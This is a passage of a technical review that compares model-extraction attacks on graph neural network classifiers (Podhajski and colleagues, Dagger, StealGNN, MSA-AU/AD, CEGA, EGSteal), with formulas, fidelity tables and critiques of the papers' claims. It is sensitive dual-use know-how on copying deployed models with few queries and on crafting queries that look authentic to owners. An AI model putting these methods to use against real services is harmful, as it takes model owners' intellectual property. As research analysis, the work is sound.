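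The alterations come from spectral graph theory, which describes a graph through the matrix $\hat{L} = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ holds each node's number of links. The eigenvalues of this matrix run from 0 to 2 and measure how sharply a pattern of values changes along the links. Two linked nodes are the simplest case:

$$\hat{L} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat{L}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = 0\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat{L}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

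Podhajski and colleagues look for pairs of graphs that differ more in their high frequencies than in their low ones. Frequency here describes how much values differ across a link, from 0 when they are equal to 2 when they are opposite. The two graphs in such a pair have the same broad communities but differ in local detail, so the surrogate learns to ignore that detail.

This assumes that the target would give nearly the same response to an altered node as to the original. The assumption is least likely to hold for nodes near a class boundary, where a small change can flip the target's label. Those nodes matter most to an attacker looking for inputs that evade the target.

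Podhajski and colleagues report better copies than Shen and colleagues did for most datasets and models, with less than half as many queries. The largest gain they highlight for a GraphSAGE surrogate is 36.8 points of accuracy, against a GIN target on Amazon. Shen and colleagues had also found that pairing difficult, so it left more room for improvement than most. The method probably depends on detailed responses. If the service returned only hard labels, all nodes in a class would have the same response, and the loss would push apart nodes with identical responses.

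### An encoder that needs no queries

A surrogate for node classification has an encoder, which turns a node and its surroundings into a vector, and a head, which turns that vector into a class. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski and colleagues use queries only to train the head, and they need only hard labels.

Podhajski and colleagues get the encoder in one of two ways. For inductive services, they use a GCN with random weights and never train it. This can work because message passing mixes information from neighbours whatever the weights are. The averaging rule that separated ethanol from dimethyl ether, for example, had no learned weights. They collect figures from earlier studies in which researchers trained only a classifier on top of a random encoder. On Reddit, a large network of posts, this gave 93.3% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for a trained encoder. The gap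 was much wider on Cora, at 69.3% against 82.3%. In the transductive setting, which includes Cora, Podhajski and colleagues therefore train the encoder by self-supervised learning, in which it learns from the unlabelled graph itself.

The attacker then computes a vector for every node they hold and runs K-means on the vectors, with one cluster per query. They query the node nearest each cluster centre, then train the head on the answers.

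The table gives the fidelity that GCN surrogates reach with 100 queries to a GraphSAGE target. CS and Physics are networks of researchers who publish together, Photo is a network of products, and WikiCS is a network of Wikipedia articles.

| Dataset | Whole surrogate trained, random queries | Random encoder, random queries | Random encoder, K-means queries | Shen and colleagues' attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
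| Reddit | 47.0% | 77.0% | 82.7% | 77.0% |
| CS | 74.5% | 74.5% | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| Physics | 91.1% | 87.8% | 92.7% | 91.6% |
| Photo | 83.3% | 87.8% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| WikiCS | 71.0% | 71.4% | 73.6% | 81.0% |

Choosing queries with K-means adds two to six points on every dataset. The random encoder helps greatly on Reddit, where 100 answers are far too few to train a whole network, but it lowers the result by three points on Physics. Shen and colleagues' older attack leads by seven points on WikiCS, contrary to Podhajski and colleagues' claim that their method consistently beats the older ones, and the margins on CS and Physics are about one point or less. However, Shen and colleagues' attack receives embeddings from the target, while the new one needs only class names. The new attack is also faster, taking about six seconds on an ordinary processor for Physics, where the older attacks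 took 5 to 16 times as long.

Other ways of choosing the 100 nodes did much worse than K-means, which picks typical nodes. On Physics, picking the nodes with the highest entropy gave 54.1% fidelity, well below the 87.8% from random choice, probably because a model trained on so few labels estimates uncertainty poorly. Greedy K-centre selection, a practical way to seek the coverage that Sener and Savarese recommend, gave 77.8%. It tries to reduce the largest distance from any node to a queried one, so it queries the most unusual nodes, whose labels reveal little about the rest.

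The gains are larger with even fewer queries. On Cora, with a GAT target, a GCN surrogate and just ten queries, training the whole surrogate gave 39.0% fidelity. The self-supervised encoder raised this to 56.3%, and choosing the queries with K-means raised it to 69.6%. Ten random queries easily miss some classes, and the surrogate can't learn a class that none of the queries cover. If Cora's seven classes were equally common, ten random papers would cover only $7\,(1-(6/7)^{10}) \approx 5.5$ of them on average. Podhajski and colleagues found on CS that their selection covers more classes than random choice when the query budget is small.

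It is unclear how much of the result comes from copying the target, since a hundred correct labels from any other source might have produced a similar model. On the Physics dataset, the target is right on 96.0% of nodes and the surrogate on 91.2%. They agree on 92.7%, so they make the same mistake on at least 1.5% of nodes, which is more than a third of the target's errors. These shared mistakes could come from copying, but two models trained separately also tend to fail on the same difficult nodes. Podhajski and colleagues did not train the same surrogate on 100 true labels, which would show how much the target's answers add.

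They ran McNemar's test on 70 test nodes and treated a high p-value as a sign that the surrogate resembles the target. A high p-value doesn't show this, because the test only compares how many nodes the surrogate alone gets right with how many the target alone gets right. Two models with equally many errors would get a high p-value even if they had no errors in common.

The approach should also work against classifiers of whole graphs, though Podhajski and colleagues tested it only on node classifiers. An attacker could run every molecule in a public database through a random network, pool each molecule's node vectors into one, cluster the pooled vectors and query one molecule per cluster. An attacker with only 60 proteins would gain little, because there would be so few to choose from.

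### Five per cent of the nodes and hard labels

Podhajski and colleagues assume an attacker who holds far more of the graph than they query. Song and colleagues designed their attack, Dagger, for the strict query limits they set. The attacker holds only 5% of the nodes, and on a sparse graph most queries are isolated nodes. Dagger queries each of these nodes once, which means 135 papers on Cora, and needs neither soft labels nor knowledge of the target's backbone.

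A normal GCN mixes in the neighbours at every layer. Dagger first computes a vector $H^{(0)}$ for each node from its features alone, using an ordinary neural network, and only then spreads these vectors along the links:

$$H^{(k)} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}\,H^{(k-1)} + \alpha H^{(0)}$$

This is a version of PageRank in which every random jump returns to the same starting node. Song and colleagues use 5 to 20 steps and an $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3. An isolated node has only a link to itself, so the formula gives $(1-\alpha)H^{(0)} + \alpha H^{(0)} = H^{(0)}$, and the node keeps its own vector at every step. Connected nodes also keep part of their starting values. If two linked nodes start at 1 and 0 and $\alpha = 0.2$, plain averaging makes both 0.5 after one step, while Dagger's rule gives 0.6 and 0.4 after the first step and every later one.

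To make more of 135 class names, Dagger uses a form of mixup. It takes two queried nodes with different returned labels $a$ and $b$, draws a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and trains the classifier on the mixture

$$\tilde{H} = \lambda H_i + (1-\lambda)H_j,\qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda e_a + (1-\lambda)e_b$$

where $e_a$ is the label that gives class $a$ a probability of 1. MSA-AD mixes pieces of real graphs and asks the target to label the result. Dagger mixes hidden vectors, which the attacker can't send to a service, so it uses no queries but has to guess the label. The guess will sometimes be wrong, since the target might put a paper halfway between two fields into a third. Song and colleagues say that mixup also helps with classes that are missing from the answers. It is hard to see how, because a mixture of two classes never contains a third, and they list nearly absent classes as a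 remaining limitation.

In the second phase, Dagger freezes everything except the final linear layer and retrains that layer to correct for lopsided answers. It draws training nodes so that every class appears equally often. If 90 answers name one class and 10 name another, it uses each of the 10 nine times as often. It also adjusts the score $f_c$ of each class by the share $\pi_c$ of answers that name it:

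$$\tilde{f}_c = f_c - \tau\log\pi_c$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the rare class gains about 1.1 relative to the common one, which triples its odds. But Dagger applies the adjustment during training, and a final layer with a bias term will learn to cancel a constant. If the surrogate then predicts from the plain scores $f_c$, the common class's odds are tripled instead. Song and colleagues describe the step both as help for rare classes and as compensation for the resampling, and their formulas fit the second description better. Partly undoing the resampling may be sensible, since the target's answers on ordinary inputs aren't evenly spread across classes either.

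The table shows fidelity against a GCN target, with the number of queries in brackets. In Attack-0, by Wu and colleagues, the attacker can also see each node's neighbours up to two links away. Song and colleagues gave CEGA hard labels instead of soft ones. The last column is for a surrogate trained on a random graph with slightly altered real features.

| Dataset | Dagger | Attack-0 | CEGA, hard labels | Random graph |
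| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 73.7% (135) | 64.3% (686) | 28.4% (133) | 27.3% (135) |
| Pubmed | 91.7% (985) | 93.9% (3,810) | 54.4% (984) | 39.2% (985) |
| Computers | 87.4% (687) | 82.7% (8,401) | 73.2% (690) | 43.3% (687) |
| Physics | 97.2% (1,724) | 97.6% (16,072) | 93.7% (1,720) | 50.6% (1,724) |

Dagger matches or beats Attack-0 on most targets with a quarter to a twelfth of the queries. On the Computers graph, Attack-0 queries 61% of the products but scores five points lower than Dagger. Attack-0's largest deficit is 18 points, on the same graph with a GAT target.

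The other comparisons are less convincing. The random-graph surrogate's scores on Cora are exactly those of a model that gives every paper the same label, and CEGA beats it by only one point. That is suspiciously poor, because Wu and colleagues' own Cora target learned from 140 labels, so 133 answers should support a much better surrogate. Losing the soft labels weakens CEGA's estimate of uncertainty, but even randomly chosen nodes should give a score above 28%. The Cora result probably reflects how Song and colleagues ran the baseline more than any weakness in choosing nodes over several rounds.

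Dagger's copy is also much less accurate on nodes where the target is uncertain. Song and colleagues measure boundary fidelity, which is agreement on nodes where the target's two highest probabilities differ by less than 0.2. For the GCN target on Cora it is 32.9%, lower than the 37.6% for Attack-0 and the roughly 50% expected from choosing at random between the target's two leading classes. Boundary fidelity is higher on the other three datasets, at 55 to 60%, but even there the copy would be unreliable for an attacker searching for inputs that cross the boundary.

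More queries improve the copy up to a point. When Song and colleagues varied the share of nodes queried from 1% to 20%, the copies were already good at 1% on Pubmed and Physics, while those on Cora and Computers improved clearly up to 5%. Beyond 10%, more queries helped little on most datasets. Querying equal numbers of nodes from each class did not reliably help. An attacker couldn't arrange this anyway, because it requires knowing the target's labels before sending the queries.

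### Generating queries from noise

Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2024) present StealGNN, an attack that requires no real graphs, in *Unveiling the Secrets without Data*. The attacker trains a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into a graph. The attacker needs to know only the service's input format, including the number of features per node.

The generator first produces a feature matrix for 250 nodes and then adds links in one of three ways. The simplest links each node only to itself. The second links nodes whose features have a cosine similarity above 0.1. The third learns a number for every possible link by hiding some of the features and having a small network reconstruct them from the neighbours.

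The attacker sends the graph to the target and gets a hard label for each node. Training then alternates between two goals. The surrogate $M_C$ learns to agree with the target $M_T$, and the generator $M_G$ learns to produce graphs on which they disagree:

$$\min_{M_C}\ \max_{M_G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[D\big(M_T(M_G(z)),\,M_C(M_G(z))\big)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the random input and $D$ measures disagreement. The idea is similar to MSA-AU's, since the surrogate learns little from graphs it already labels correctly.

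To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how changing the graph changes the disagreement. That depends partly on the target's gradients, which the attacker can't see. Zhuang and colleagues try three solutions.

Type I estimates the missing gradient by sending slightly altered graphs. It moves the graph by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in a random direction $u_i$, measures the change in the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and averages over $m$ directions:

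$$\hat{\nabla}\mathcal{L}(G) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{d\,\big(\mathcal{L}(G+\varepsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(G)\big)}{\varepsilon}\,u_i$$

where $d$ is the number of values that describe the graph. For a simple function such as $x^2$ at $x = 3$, a step of 0.01 gives $(9.0601-9)/0.01 = 6.01$, close to the true slope of 6. StealGNN is in a much harder position. On Cora, the features of a 250-node graph are 358,250 numbers, and Zhuang and colleagues use two directions.

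Hard labels cause a further problem. A tiny change to a graph nearly always leaves the target's labels unchanged, so the target contributes nothing to the measured difference. Zhuang and colleagues first soften the labels, for example by replacing a probability of 1 with one slightly below it, but softened labels don't respond to tiny changes either. Type I therefore usually measures a noisy version of the surrogate's own gradient, and uses extra queries to do so.

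Type II uses the surrogate's exact gradient and treats the target's labels as fixed. Type III trains two surrogates and rewards the generator for graphs on which their predictions differ. On any such graph, at least one prediction must differ from the target's label, so training on that label will correct it. The final copy averages the two surrogates' predictions.

The table gives fidelity for a GCN target in the inductive setting, using the version with learned links.

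| Dataset | Real training data | Untrained generator | Type I | Type II | Type III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 92.8% | 81.8% | 94.0% | 93.7% | 93.8% |
| Pubmed | 97.9% | 76.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Computers | 87.3% | 63.9% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 85.9% | 68.6% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 80.8% |

The three types score within about a point of one another, as expected if Type I gains little from its estimates. All three do nearly as well as an attacker who has the real training data. Zhuang and colleagues attribute these results to the variety of the learned links, but the version with no links does almost as well, with 93.4% on Cora and 83.2% on Computers for Type III. The features therefore seem to account for most of the attack's success on these targets.

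The generator's reported learning rate makes it hard to tell what the generator contributes. Zhuang and colleagues give the rate as 0.000001, with two training steps in each of 100 rounds. At that rate, their training method would typically move each weight by no more than about 0.0002 in total. A generator that has changed so little should produce much the same features as an untrained one, yet the reported difference between the two is 12 to 20 points. The learning rate may be a misprint, or the untrained baseline may suffer from something else, such as badly chosen links.

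StealGNN's budget of "100 queries" also involves far more than 100 answers, because each query is a graph of 250 nodes. Podhajski and colleagues therefore count 25,000 node queries, about ten times the number of papers in Cora. Even that count may be too low, because the published pseudocode generates a new graph for each of the surrogate's five training steps per round. This would require labels for 125,000 nodes, not counting any extra queries for the generator.

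Attempts to repeat StealGNN have had mixed results. When Podhajski and colleagues limited it to 100 nodes, fewer than it was designed for, fidelity fell to between 13 and 55%. Song and colleagues report that its predictions collapsed in their setting, and they replaced its generated graphs with real ones. Zhao and colleagues used versions of StealGNN as the data-free attacks in GraphIP-Bench and found that, on most graphs, they were competitive with attacks that use real data. Data-free extraction can evidently work, but it seems to depend heavily on the settings and on a large query budget.

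The attack would be much harder against a graph classifier, which returns only one label per graph, than against a node classifier, which labels all 250 nodes of a generated graph. To collect 25,000 labels, the attacker would need to send 25,000 graphs instead of 100.

### Budget curves and homophily

GraphIP-Bench shows how fidelity grows with the budget when every attack gets the same number of queries. For Wu and colleagues' attacks, it rises quickly up to a budget of about 0.5, half the largest one tested, and then levels off. At medium budgets, the strongest attacks exceed 90% fidelity on most of the ten graphs. Computers is a difficult case:

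| Attack | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 | Budget 1.00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack-0 | 51.0% | 67.3% | 80.5% |
| Attack-4 | 38.4% | 37.9% | 83.7% |
| CEGA | 36.0% | 36.7% | 54.1% |
| DeFazio and Ramesh's attack | 35.5% | 25.7% | 22.8% |
| Data-free, soft labels | 67.5% | 73.7% | 55.8% |
| Data-free, two surrogates | 72.9% | 66.7% | 82.1% |

Using twenty times as many queries raises Attack-0's score by about 30 points, with most of the gain coming from the first doubling. Two of the attacks score lower with the most queries than with the fewest. More answers shouldn't make a copy worse, so this probably comes from unstable training, and the results for most of these attacks vary by 10 points or more between runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that what an attack gets out of each query matters more than the number of queries. The flat curves support this, as do Podhajski and colleagues'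 results from ten queries on Cora.

Graphs also differ in how easily a model trained on them can be copied, and Zhao and colleagues attribute part of this to homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. For a graph with a set of links $E$ and node labels $y$, edge homophily is

$$h = \frac{\big|\{(u,v)\in E : y_u = y_v\}\big|}{|E|}$$

In a chain of four papers labelled physics, physics, biology, biology, two of the three links join papers with the same label, so $h = 2/3$.

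Message passing works well on homophilic graphs because neighbours give extra evidence about a node's class. Suppose nodes in one class have an average feature value of +1 and nodes in the other have an average of −1. If a fraction $h$ of a node's neighbours share its class, the expected average over the neighbours of a node in the first class is $h - (1-h) = 2h - 1$. With $h = 0.8$ this is 0.6, which clearly indicates the first class. With $h = 0.5$ it is 0, so the average doesn't help identify the class.

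Several attacks rely on homophily, the tendency of neighbours to share a class. Attack-0 fills in missing features by averaging over neighbours, and an encoder with random weights produces useful clusters partly because averaging pulls nodes of the same class together. When neighbours mostly belong to other classes, both methods mix up the classes they need to separate. Low homophily doesn't have to make these attacks fail, however. With $h = 0.1$, the average in the example is −0.8, which identifies the class as well as +0.8 does once a model has learned to reverse the sign.

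RomanEmpire has the lowest homophily in the benchmark, at 0.291. The strongest attacks that use real data reach 77% fidelity there at a budget of 0.25, compared with over 90% on most graphs. DeFazio and Ramesh's attack reaches only 21.9%, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that it assumes homophily. However, the attack also does poorly on two homophilic graphs, with about 26% on OGBN-Arxiv and between 23 and 36% at the budgets shown for Computers, so its result on RomanEmpire is weak evidence for that assumption.

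The other evidence is also ambiguous. AmazonRatings has a homophily of 0.452, yet the best attacks still reach at least 93% fidelity on it. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its labels, which are ratings from 1 to 5, so even when neighbours' ratings differ, they are often close. OGBN-Arxiv has a homophily of 0.699 but 40 classes, and the strongest attacks reach only 75 to 82% fidelity, about the same as on RomanEmpire. The benchmark has only two heterophilic graphs, and attacks do poorly on one and well on the other, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty on RomanEmpire comes from low homophily and how much from the task itself.

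For graph classifiers, this measure doesn't apply directly, because the label belongs to the whole molecule and its atoms have none of their own.

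## How much uncertainty and diversity add to the copy

To measure what uncertainty and diversity add, Zhu and colleagues ran their three attacks and four simpler ones against twelve targets, one for each combination of four datasets and three backbones. The surrogate always had the same backbone as the target. In the "seeds only" attack, the attacker trains the surrogate on the target's labels for the real seed graphs and makes no further queries. In the "random graphs" attack, the attacker also sends as many synthetic graphs as the other attacks do, but generates them at random to follow the distribution of the real graphs. The table gives average fidelity over five runs.

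| Dataset | Backbone | Seeds only | Random graphs | JbDA | T-RND | MSA-AU | MSA-AD | MSA-AUD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENZYMES | GraphSAGE | 0.435 | 0.519 | 0.494 | 0.546 | 0.577 | 0.669 | 0.694 |
| ENZYMES | GCN | 0.760 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.827 | 0.854 | 0.890 | 0.892 |
| ENZYMES | GIN | 0.202 | 0.346 | 0.452 | 0.448 | 0.452 | 0.502 | 0.600 |
| COIL-DEL | GraphSAGE | 0.228 | 0.497 | 0.477 | 0.465 | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.661 |
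| COIL-DEL | GCN | 0.211 | 0.471 | 0.515 | 0.489 | 0.616 | 0.691 | 0.721 |
| COIL-DEL | GIN | 0.222 | 0.516 | 0.458 | 0.461 | 0.589 | 0.665 | 0.713 |
| NCI1 | GraphSAGE | 0.843 | 0.873 | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.944 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| NCI1 | GCN | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.969 |
| NCI1 | GIN | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.919 |
| TRIANGLES | GraphSAGE | 0.347 | 0.475 | 0.559 | 0.565 | 0.609 | 0.623 | 0.632 |
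| TRIANGLES | GCN | 0.425 | 0.647 | 0.685 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.714 |
| TRIANGLES | GIN | 0.521 | 0.642 | 0.633 | 0.625 | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0.775 |

### More queries or better queries

About half of MSA-AUD's average gain over the seeds comes from making more queries, since querying random graphs achieves that much. The average over all twelve rows (arithmetic, like the other averages in this section) is 0.494 for the seeds, 0.632 for random graphs and 0.771 for MSA-AUD. On COIL-DEL with GraphSAGE, random graphs gain 27 points over the seeds and MSA-AUD gains 43.

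The random graphs achieve this without looking much like real ones. Their triangle counts are off by 99 on average, in a dataset where a typical graph has about 34 triangles. Papernot and colleagues found random noise useless for copying image classifiers, but here the surrogate also trains on the seeds, and the random graphs share some of the real graphs' statistics.

On NCI1, by contrast, random graphs bring only about a fifth of the gain, and with GIN they bring none, although Zhu and colleagues write that every method with synthetic graphs gave a significant boost. The attacker starts with 411 labelled compounds and only two classes, so the surrogate probably already classifies the easy compounds correctly and needs well-chosen queries to improve on the rest.

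MSA-AD beats MSA-AU in eight of the table's twelve rows. On ENZYMES and COIL-DEL it leads in all six rows, by 4 to 9 points. On NCI1 and TRIANGLES the two are never more than 1.6 points apart, and MSA-AU is ahead in four of the six rows. The attacker has about ten seeds per class on ENZYMES and four on COIL-DEL, compared with 45 on TRIANGLES and about 205 on NCI1. Mixing therefore seems to help most when the attacker has very few examples of each class.

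MSA-AUD beats both MSA-AU and MSA-AD in every row, leading the better of the two by 2.5 points on average. ENZYMES with GIN accounts for a third of the total lead across all rows, and the median lead is 1.5 points. Adding mixing to MSA-AU raises its average by 5.9 points, while adding the uncertainty edits to MSA-AD raises its average by 2.7.

Zhu and colleagues give no measure of spread, so the small margins are hard to judge. ENZYMES has at most 120 test graphs. At a fidelity of 0.69, the random choice of test graphs alone gives a standard error of about four points per run, or two for an average of five runs with fresh test sets. MSA-AUD's lead of 2.5 points over MSA-AD with GraphSAGE is not much more than that. Its consistent lead across rows is better evidence. If the three attacks were equally good, MSA-AUD would come first on all twelve targets about once in 530,000 tries. Even if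 the three backbones on each dataset counted as one test, this would happen only once in 81 tries.

### Other differences between the attacks

The seeds-only attack is a poor baseline for judging the quality of synthetic queries, because it makes 60 queries on ENZYMES while the other attacks make 1,260. The other attacks also retrain the surrogate after each of the 20 rounds, so any advantage they have may come from longer training. Random graphs are a fairer baseline.

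MSA-AD also changes node features, which MSA-AU never does, and on a typical COIL-DEL graph it changes nothing else. Its lead of 6 to 8 points over MSA-AU on that dataset must therefore come almost entirely from the new features. Their diversity could explain the lead, or the target may depend so heavily on features that varying them in any way would help. Zhu and colleagues did not test an attack that shifted the features at random without mixing graphs, which would help to separate these explanations.

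The table also lacks the natural control for uncertainty, which would randomly flip the same number of edges as MSA-AU under the same limits on the graph's statistics. The nearest substitutes are JbDA and T-RND, which both average 0.653, compared with 0.713 for MSA-AU. But these two also use the surrogate's gradient, and they distort the graphs much more, so part of MSA-AU's six-point lead may come from sending more realistic graphs.

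Zhu and colleagues ran the most useful control on COIL-DEL, in a parameter study that combined MSA-AD's mixing with JbDA and with T-RND, so that these attacks changed features too. The combinations gave only marginal improvements in some cases, and MSA-AUD stayed ahead at every share of mixed nodes. The particular edits that MSA-AU makes therefore add something to mixing, though the test doesn't show whether this is because they are more uncertain or more realistic.

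In the same study, mixing a larger share of nodes generally improved MSA-AD but made little difference to MSA-AUD. Zhu and colleagues also varied how much of the adjacency matrix the attacker may change. MSA-AU's fidelity grew almost in proportion to the number of edges changed, and the attack already worked fairly well with a 1% limit. For a COIL-DEL graph, 1% is about two edges and the usual 5% is about eleven.

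This steady growth suggests that editing on COIL-DEL usually stopped because it reached the cap. If the limits on the graph's statistics had stopped most edits early, raising the cap would have changed little. The growth doesn't show that uncertainty caused the improvement, because each extra edit also moves the graph further from its seed and so makes the pool more varied. Raising the cap affected MSA-AUD less, perhaps because mixing had already added some of that variety.

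The ranking of the attacks can change when the surrogate's backbone differs from the target's. Against a GraphSAGE target on COIL-DEL, a GCN surrogate reached 0.308 with MSA-AU, 0.287 with MSA-AUD and 0.267 with MSA-AD. Random graphs gave 0.111, the same as the seeds alone. Against GCN and GIN targets, MSA-AUD was still the best attack with a mismatched surrogate.

### Copying a target that is usually wrong

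In GraphIP-Bench, Zhao and colleagues later tested six attacks on whole graphs, using undefended targets and a budget of 0.25, which is at most 150 proteins on ENZYMES. MEA0 is their version of Wu and colleagues' Attack-0. A whole-graph query has no unseen neighbours to fill in, so MEA0 presumably consists of querying real graphs and training on the answers.

| Attack | Fidelity, ENZYMES | Fidelity, PROTEINS |
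| --- | --- | --- |
| MEA0 | 92.2 ± 1.7% | 95.5 ± 2.9% |
| CEGA | 88.7 ± 3.1% | 97.1 ± 1.2% |
| Data-free, soft labels | 93.0 ± 0.3% | 97.5 ± 0.7% |
| Data-free, hard labels | 90.6 ± 3.8% | 96.3 ± 0.6% |
| DeFazio and Ramesh's attack | 84.6 ± 3.3% | 90.2 ± 1.2% |
| MEA1 | 29.4 ± 3.8% | 63.4 ± 2.1% |

CEGA, which chooses its queries for centrality, uncertainty and diversity, is 3.5 points behind MEA0 on ENZYMES and 1.6 points ahead on PROTEINS. With three runs per attack and this much variation, neither difference is convincing. CEGA may even have had an advantage, because in a related test on whole graphs, Zhao and colleagues list it as using soft labels and MEA0 as using hard ones. CEGA also ranks nodes within one large graph, so it is unclear what centrality means for a set of separate proteins.

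The bigger problem is that the basic attack leaves little room for improvement. On ENZYMES this seems to be because of the target, whose predictions have little to do with the true enzyme classes and are right for only 24.8% of proteins. A surrogate with 92.2% fidelity gives the same answer as the target on 92.2% of proteins, and that shared answer can be correct on at most 24.8%. The two therefore give the same wrong answer on at least 67.4% of proteins, so the surrogate repeats at least 89% of the target's mistakes.

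The rule may also be simple. ENZYMES has six equally common classes, so a target that only ever used two labels could still be right on up to a third of the proteins, and copying it would be a two-class problem. Results from the data-free attacks fit this idea. One of them has the highest fidelity on ENZYMES, although it uses no real proteins and gets only one answer per generated graph.

MEA1's score of 29.4%, however, makes it unlikely that the target almost always gives the same answer. If the target gave one answer 80% of the time, even a poor attack should score far higher, unless it failed in some other way.

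How easily an ENZYMES classifier can be copied depends heavily on the model used. For a watermarking test, Zhao and colleagues trained a larger GraphSAGE target with four layers of 160 units, and the median fidelity over twelve attacks was only 37.5%, though the watermark may have contributed to this. Zhu and colleagues' results also vary widely without a watermark. Their seeds-only attack reached 0.760 against a GCN and 0.202 against a GIN, where blind guessing would give about 0.167. GraphIP-Bench also uses a small GCN by default, and almost any reasonable set of queries was enough to copy the target in its graph-level test. The test therefore can't show that choosing queries carefully is pointless.

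### More variety without more queries

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, attack classifiers that predict a class for each molecule and explain the prediction with an importance score for every atom. Their attack, EGSteal, uses these scores to guide the surrogate's training and to make extra training graphs.

The surrogate computes its own importance scores with a method called Graph-CAM. If $F_{k,v}$ is entry $k$ of atom $v$'s vector before pooling, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that the final layer gives that entry for the predicted class $c$, the score is

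$$E'_v = \sum_k w_k^c\,F_{k,v}$$

Ma and colleagues train the surrogate to put the atoms in the same order of importance as the target does. They compare the order because different explanation methods use different scales. For a pair of atoms where the target ranks $i$ above $j$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(E'_i-E'_j)}}$$

The loss is 0.13 if the surrogate scores $i$ two points above $j$, and 2.13 if it scores $i$ two points below. The explanation can contain far more information than the label. A hard label on NCI1 gives at most one bit, while a complete ranking of 30 atoms could give up to 108 bits.

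To make extra training graphs, the attacker removes some of a molecule's least important atoms, or changes their links, and keeps the label that the target gave the original molecule. For example, the earlier classifier labels a molecule an alcohol when its pooled number exceeds 0.65. Ethanol's three atoms have importance scores of 1, 0.67 and 0.5 for that class, and the oxygen has the lowest. Removing it leaves two carbons and a pooled number of 1, so the target still classifies the molecule as an alcohol. The label is chemically wrong, but it matches the target's output, and the attacker gets it without querying the target about the new graph.

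The method assumes that changing unimportant atoms doesn't change the prediction. This assumption is least safe for molecules close to the boundary, where a small edit can flip the label, and those are the molecules that MSA-AU tries to create. An attacker who combined the two methods might therefore train the surrogate on many wrong labels. Ma and colleagues report advantages over conventional attacks on molecular datasets, but their attacker also receives more information per query than Zhu and colleagues' attacker.

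### Uncertain nodes and typical nodes

Node-level studies separate uncertainty from diversity more clearly, because the attacker selects real nodes and every selection rule gets the same number of queries. *CEGA* (2025) compares its attack with random selection and two older methods, GRAIN and AGE. GRAIN selects influential and varied nodes, while AGE also uses the model's uncertainty. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy, with GRAIN represented by whichever of its two versions did better on average.

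| Dataset | Random | GRAIN | AGE | CEGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoauthorCS | 88.8% | 89.8% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| CoauthorPhysics | 91.5% | 93.4% | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Computers | 83.8% | 83.9% | 85.1% | 86.0% |
| Photo | 90.2% | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| Cora_Full, a larger version of Cora | 49.7% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 52.7% |
| DBLP | 69.1% | 68.4% | 72.4% | 73.3% |

The order is similar to that in Zhu and colleagues' results. Combining the criteria is usually best, with modest gains of 2 to 4 points over random selection. But the three methods differ in more than one respect, so the gaps between the columns do not measure the effect of any single criterion.

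In GraphIP-Bench, Zhao and colleagues found CEGA very unstable on the Computers graph and blamed the high number of links per product. An unstable target could explain the results at least as well. In one of their tests on Computers, the target's accuracy was 44.6%, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points over three runs. In *CEGA*, the surrogates on the same graph reach 86.0% accuracy and vary by only 0.4 points.

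Podhajski and colleagues compared individual selection rules. The table gives the fidelity of a GCN surrogate after 100 queries to a GraphSAGE target.

| Rule for choosing queries | Physics | CS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K-means: the node nearest each cluster centre | 92.7% | 79.2% |
| Herding: nodes whose average stays close to that of all nodes | 87.8% | 76.8% |
| Random | 87.8% | 74.5% |
| Margin: the closest contest between two classes | 83.4% | 76.1% |
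| K-centre: reduce the largest distance to a queried node | 77.8% | 55.0% |
| Farthest-first: the node farthest from those already chosen | 77.2% | 55.0% |
| Entropy: the most evenly spread prediction | 54.1% | 58.1% |

K-means, K-centre and farthest-first all select diverse queries, but only K-means beats random selection. So spreading out the queries helps only if they still resemble most of the data.

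The choice of uncertainty measure also matters a lot, with margin beating entropy by 29 points on Physics and 18 on CS. An attacker who picks the highest-entropy nodes from among thousands can easily end up with a set of outliers. MSA-AU is less exposed to this because it starts from a real graph and changes only a few edges. Besides hiding the queries from the owner, its authenticity constraint may therefore keep the search for uncertainty among graphs that are worth learning about.

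### When each property helps

When the attacker has only the seeds, the difficulty of stealing a model is strongly correlated with the number of classes, as Zhu and colleagues conclude. The correlation is much weaker after 20 rounds of MSA-AUD, as the averages over the three backbones show. The last column corrects the fidelity $f$ for chance agreement using $(f-1/C)/(1-1/C)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. This assumes that the target uses all classes equally often.

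| Dataset | Classes | Seeds per class | Seeds only | MSA-AUD | MSA-AUD, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCI1 | 2 | 205 | 0.857 | 0.950 | 0.90 |
| ENZYMES | 6 | 10 | 0.466 | 0.729 | 0.67 |
| TRIANGLES | 10 | 45 | 0.431 | 0.707 | 0.67 |
| COIL-DEL | 100 | 4 | 0.220 | 0.698 | 0.70 |

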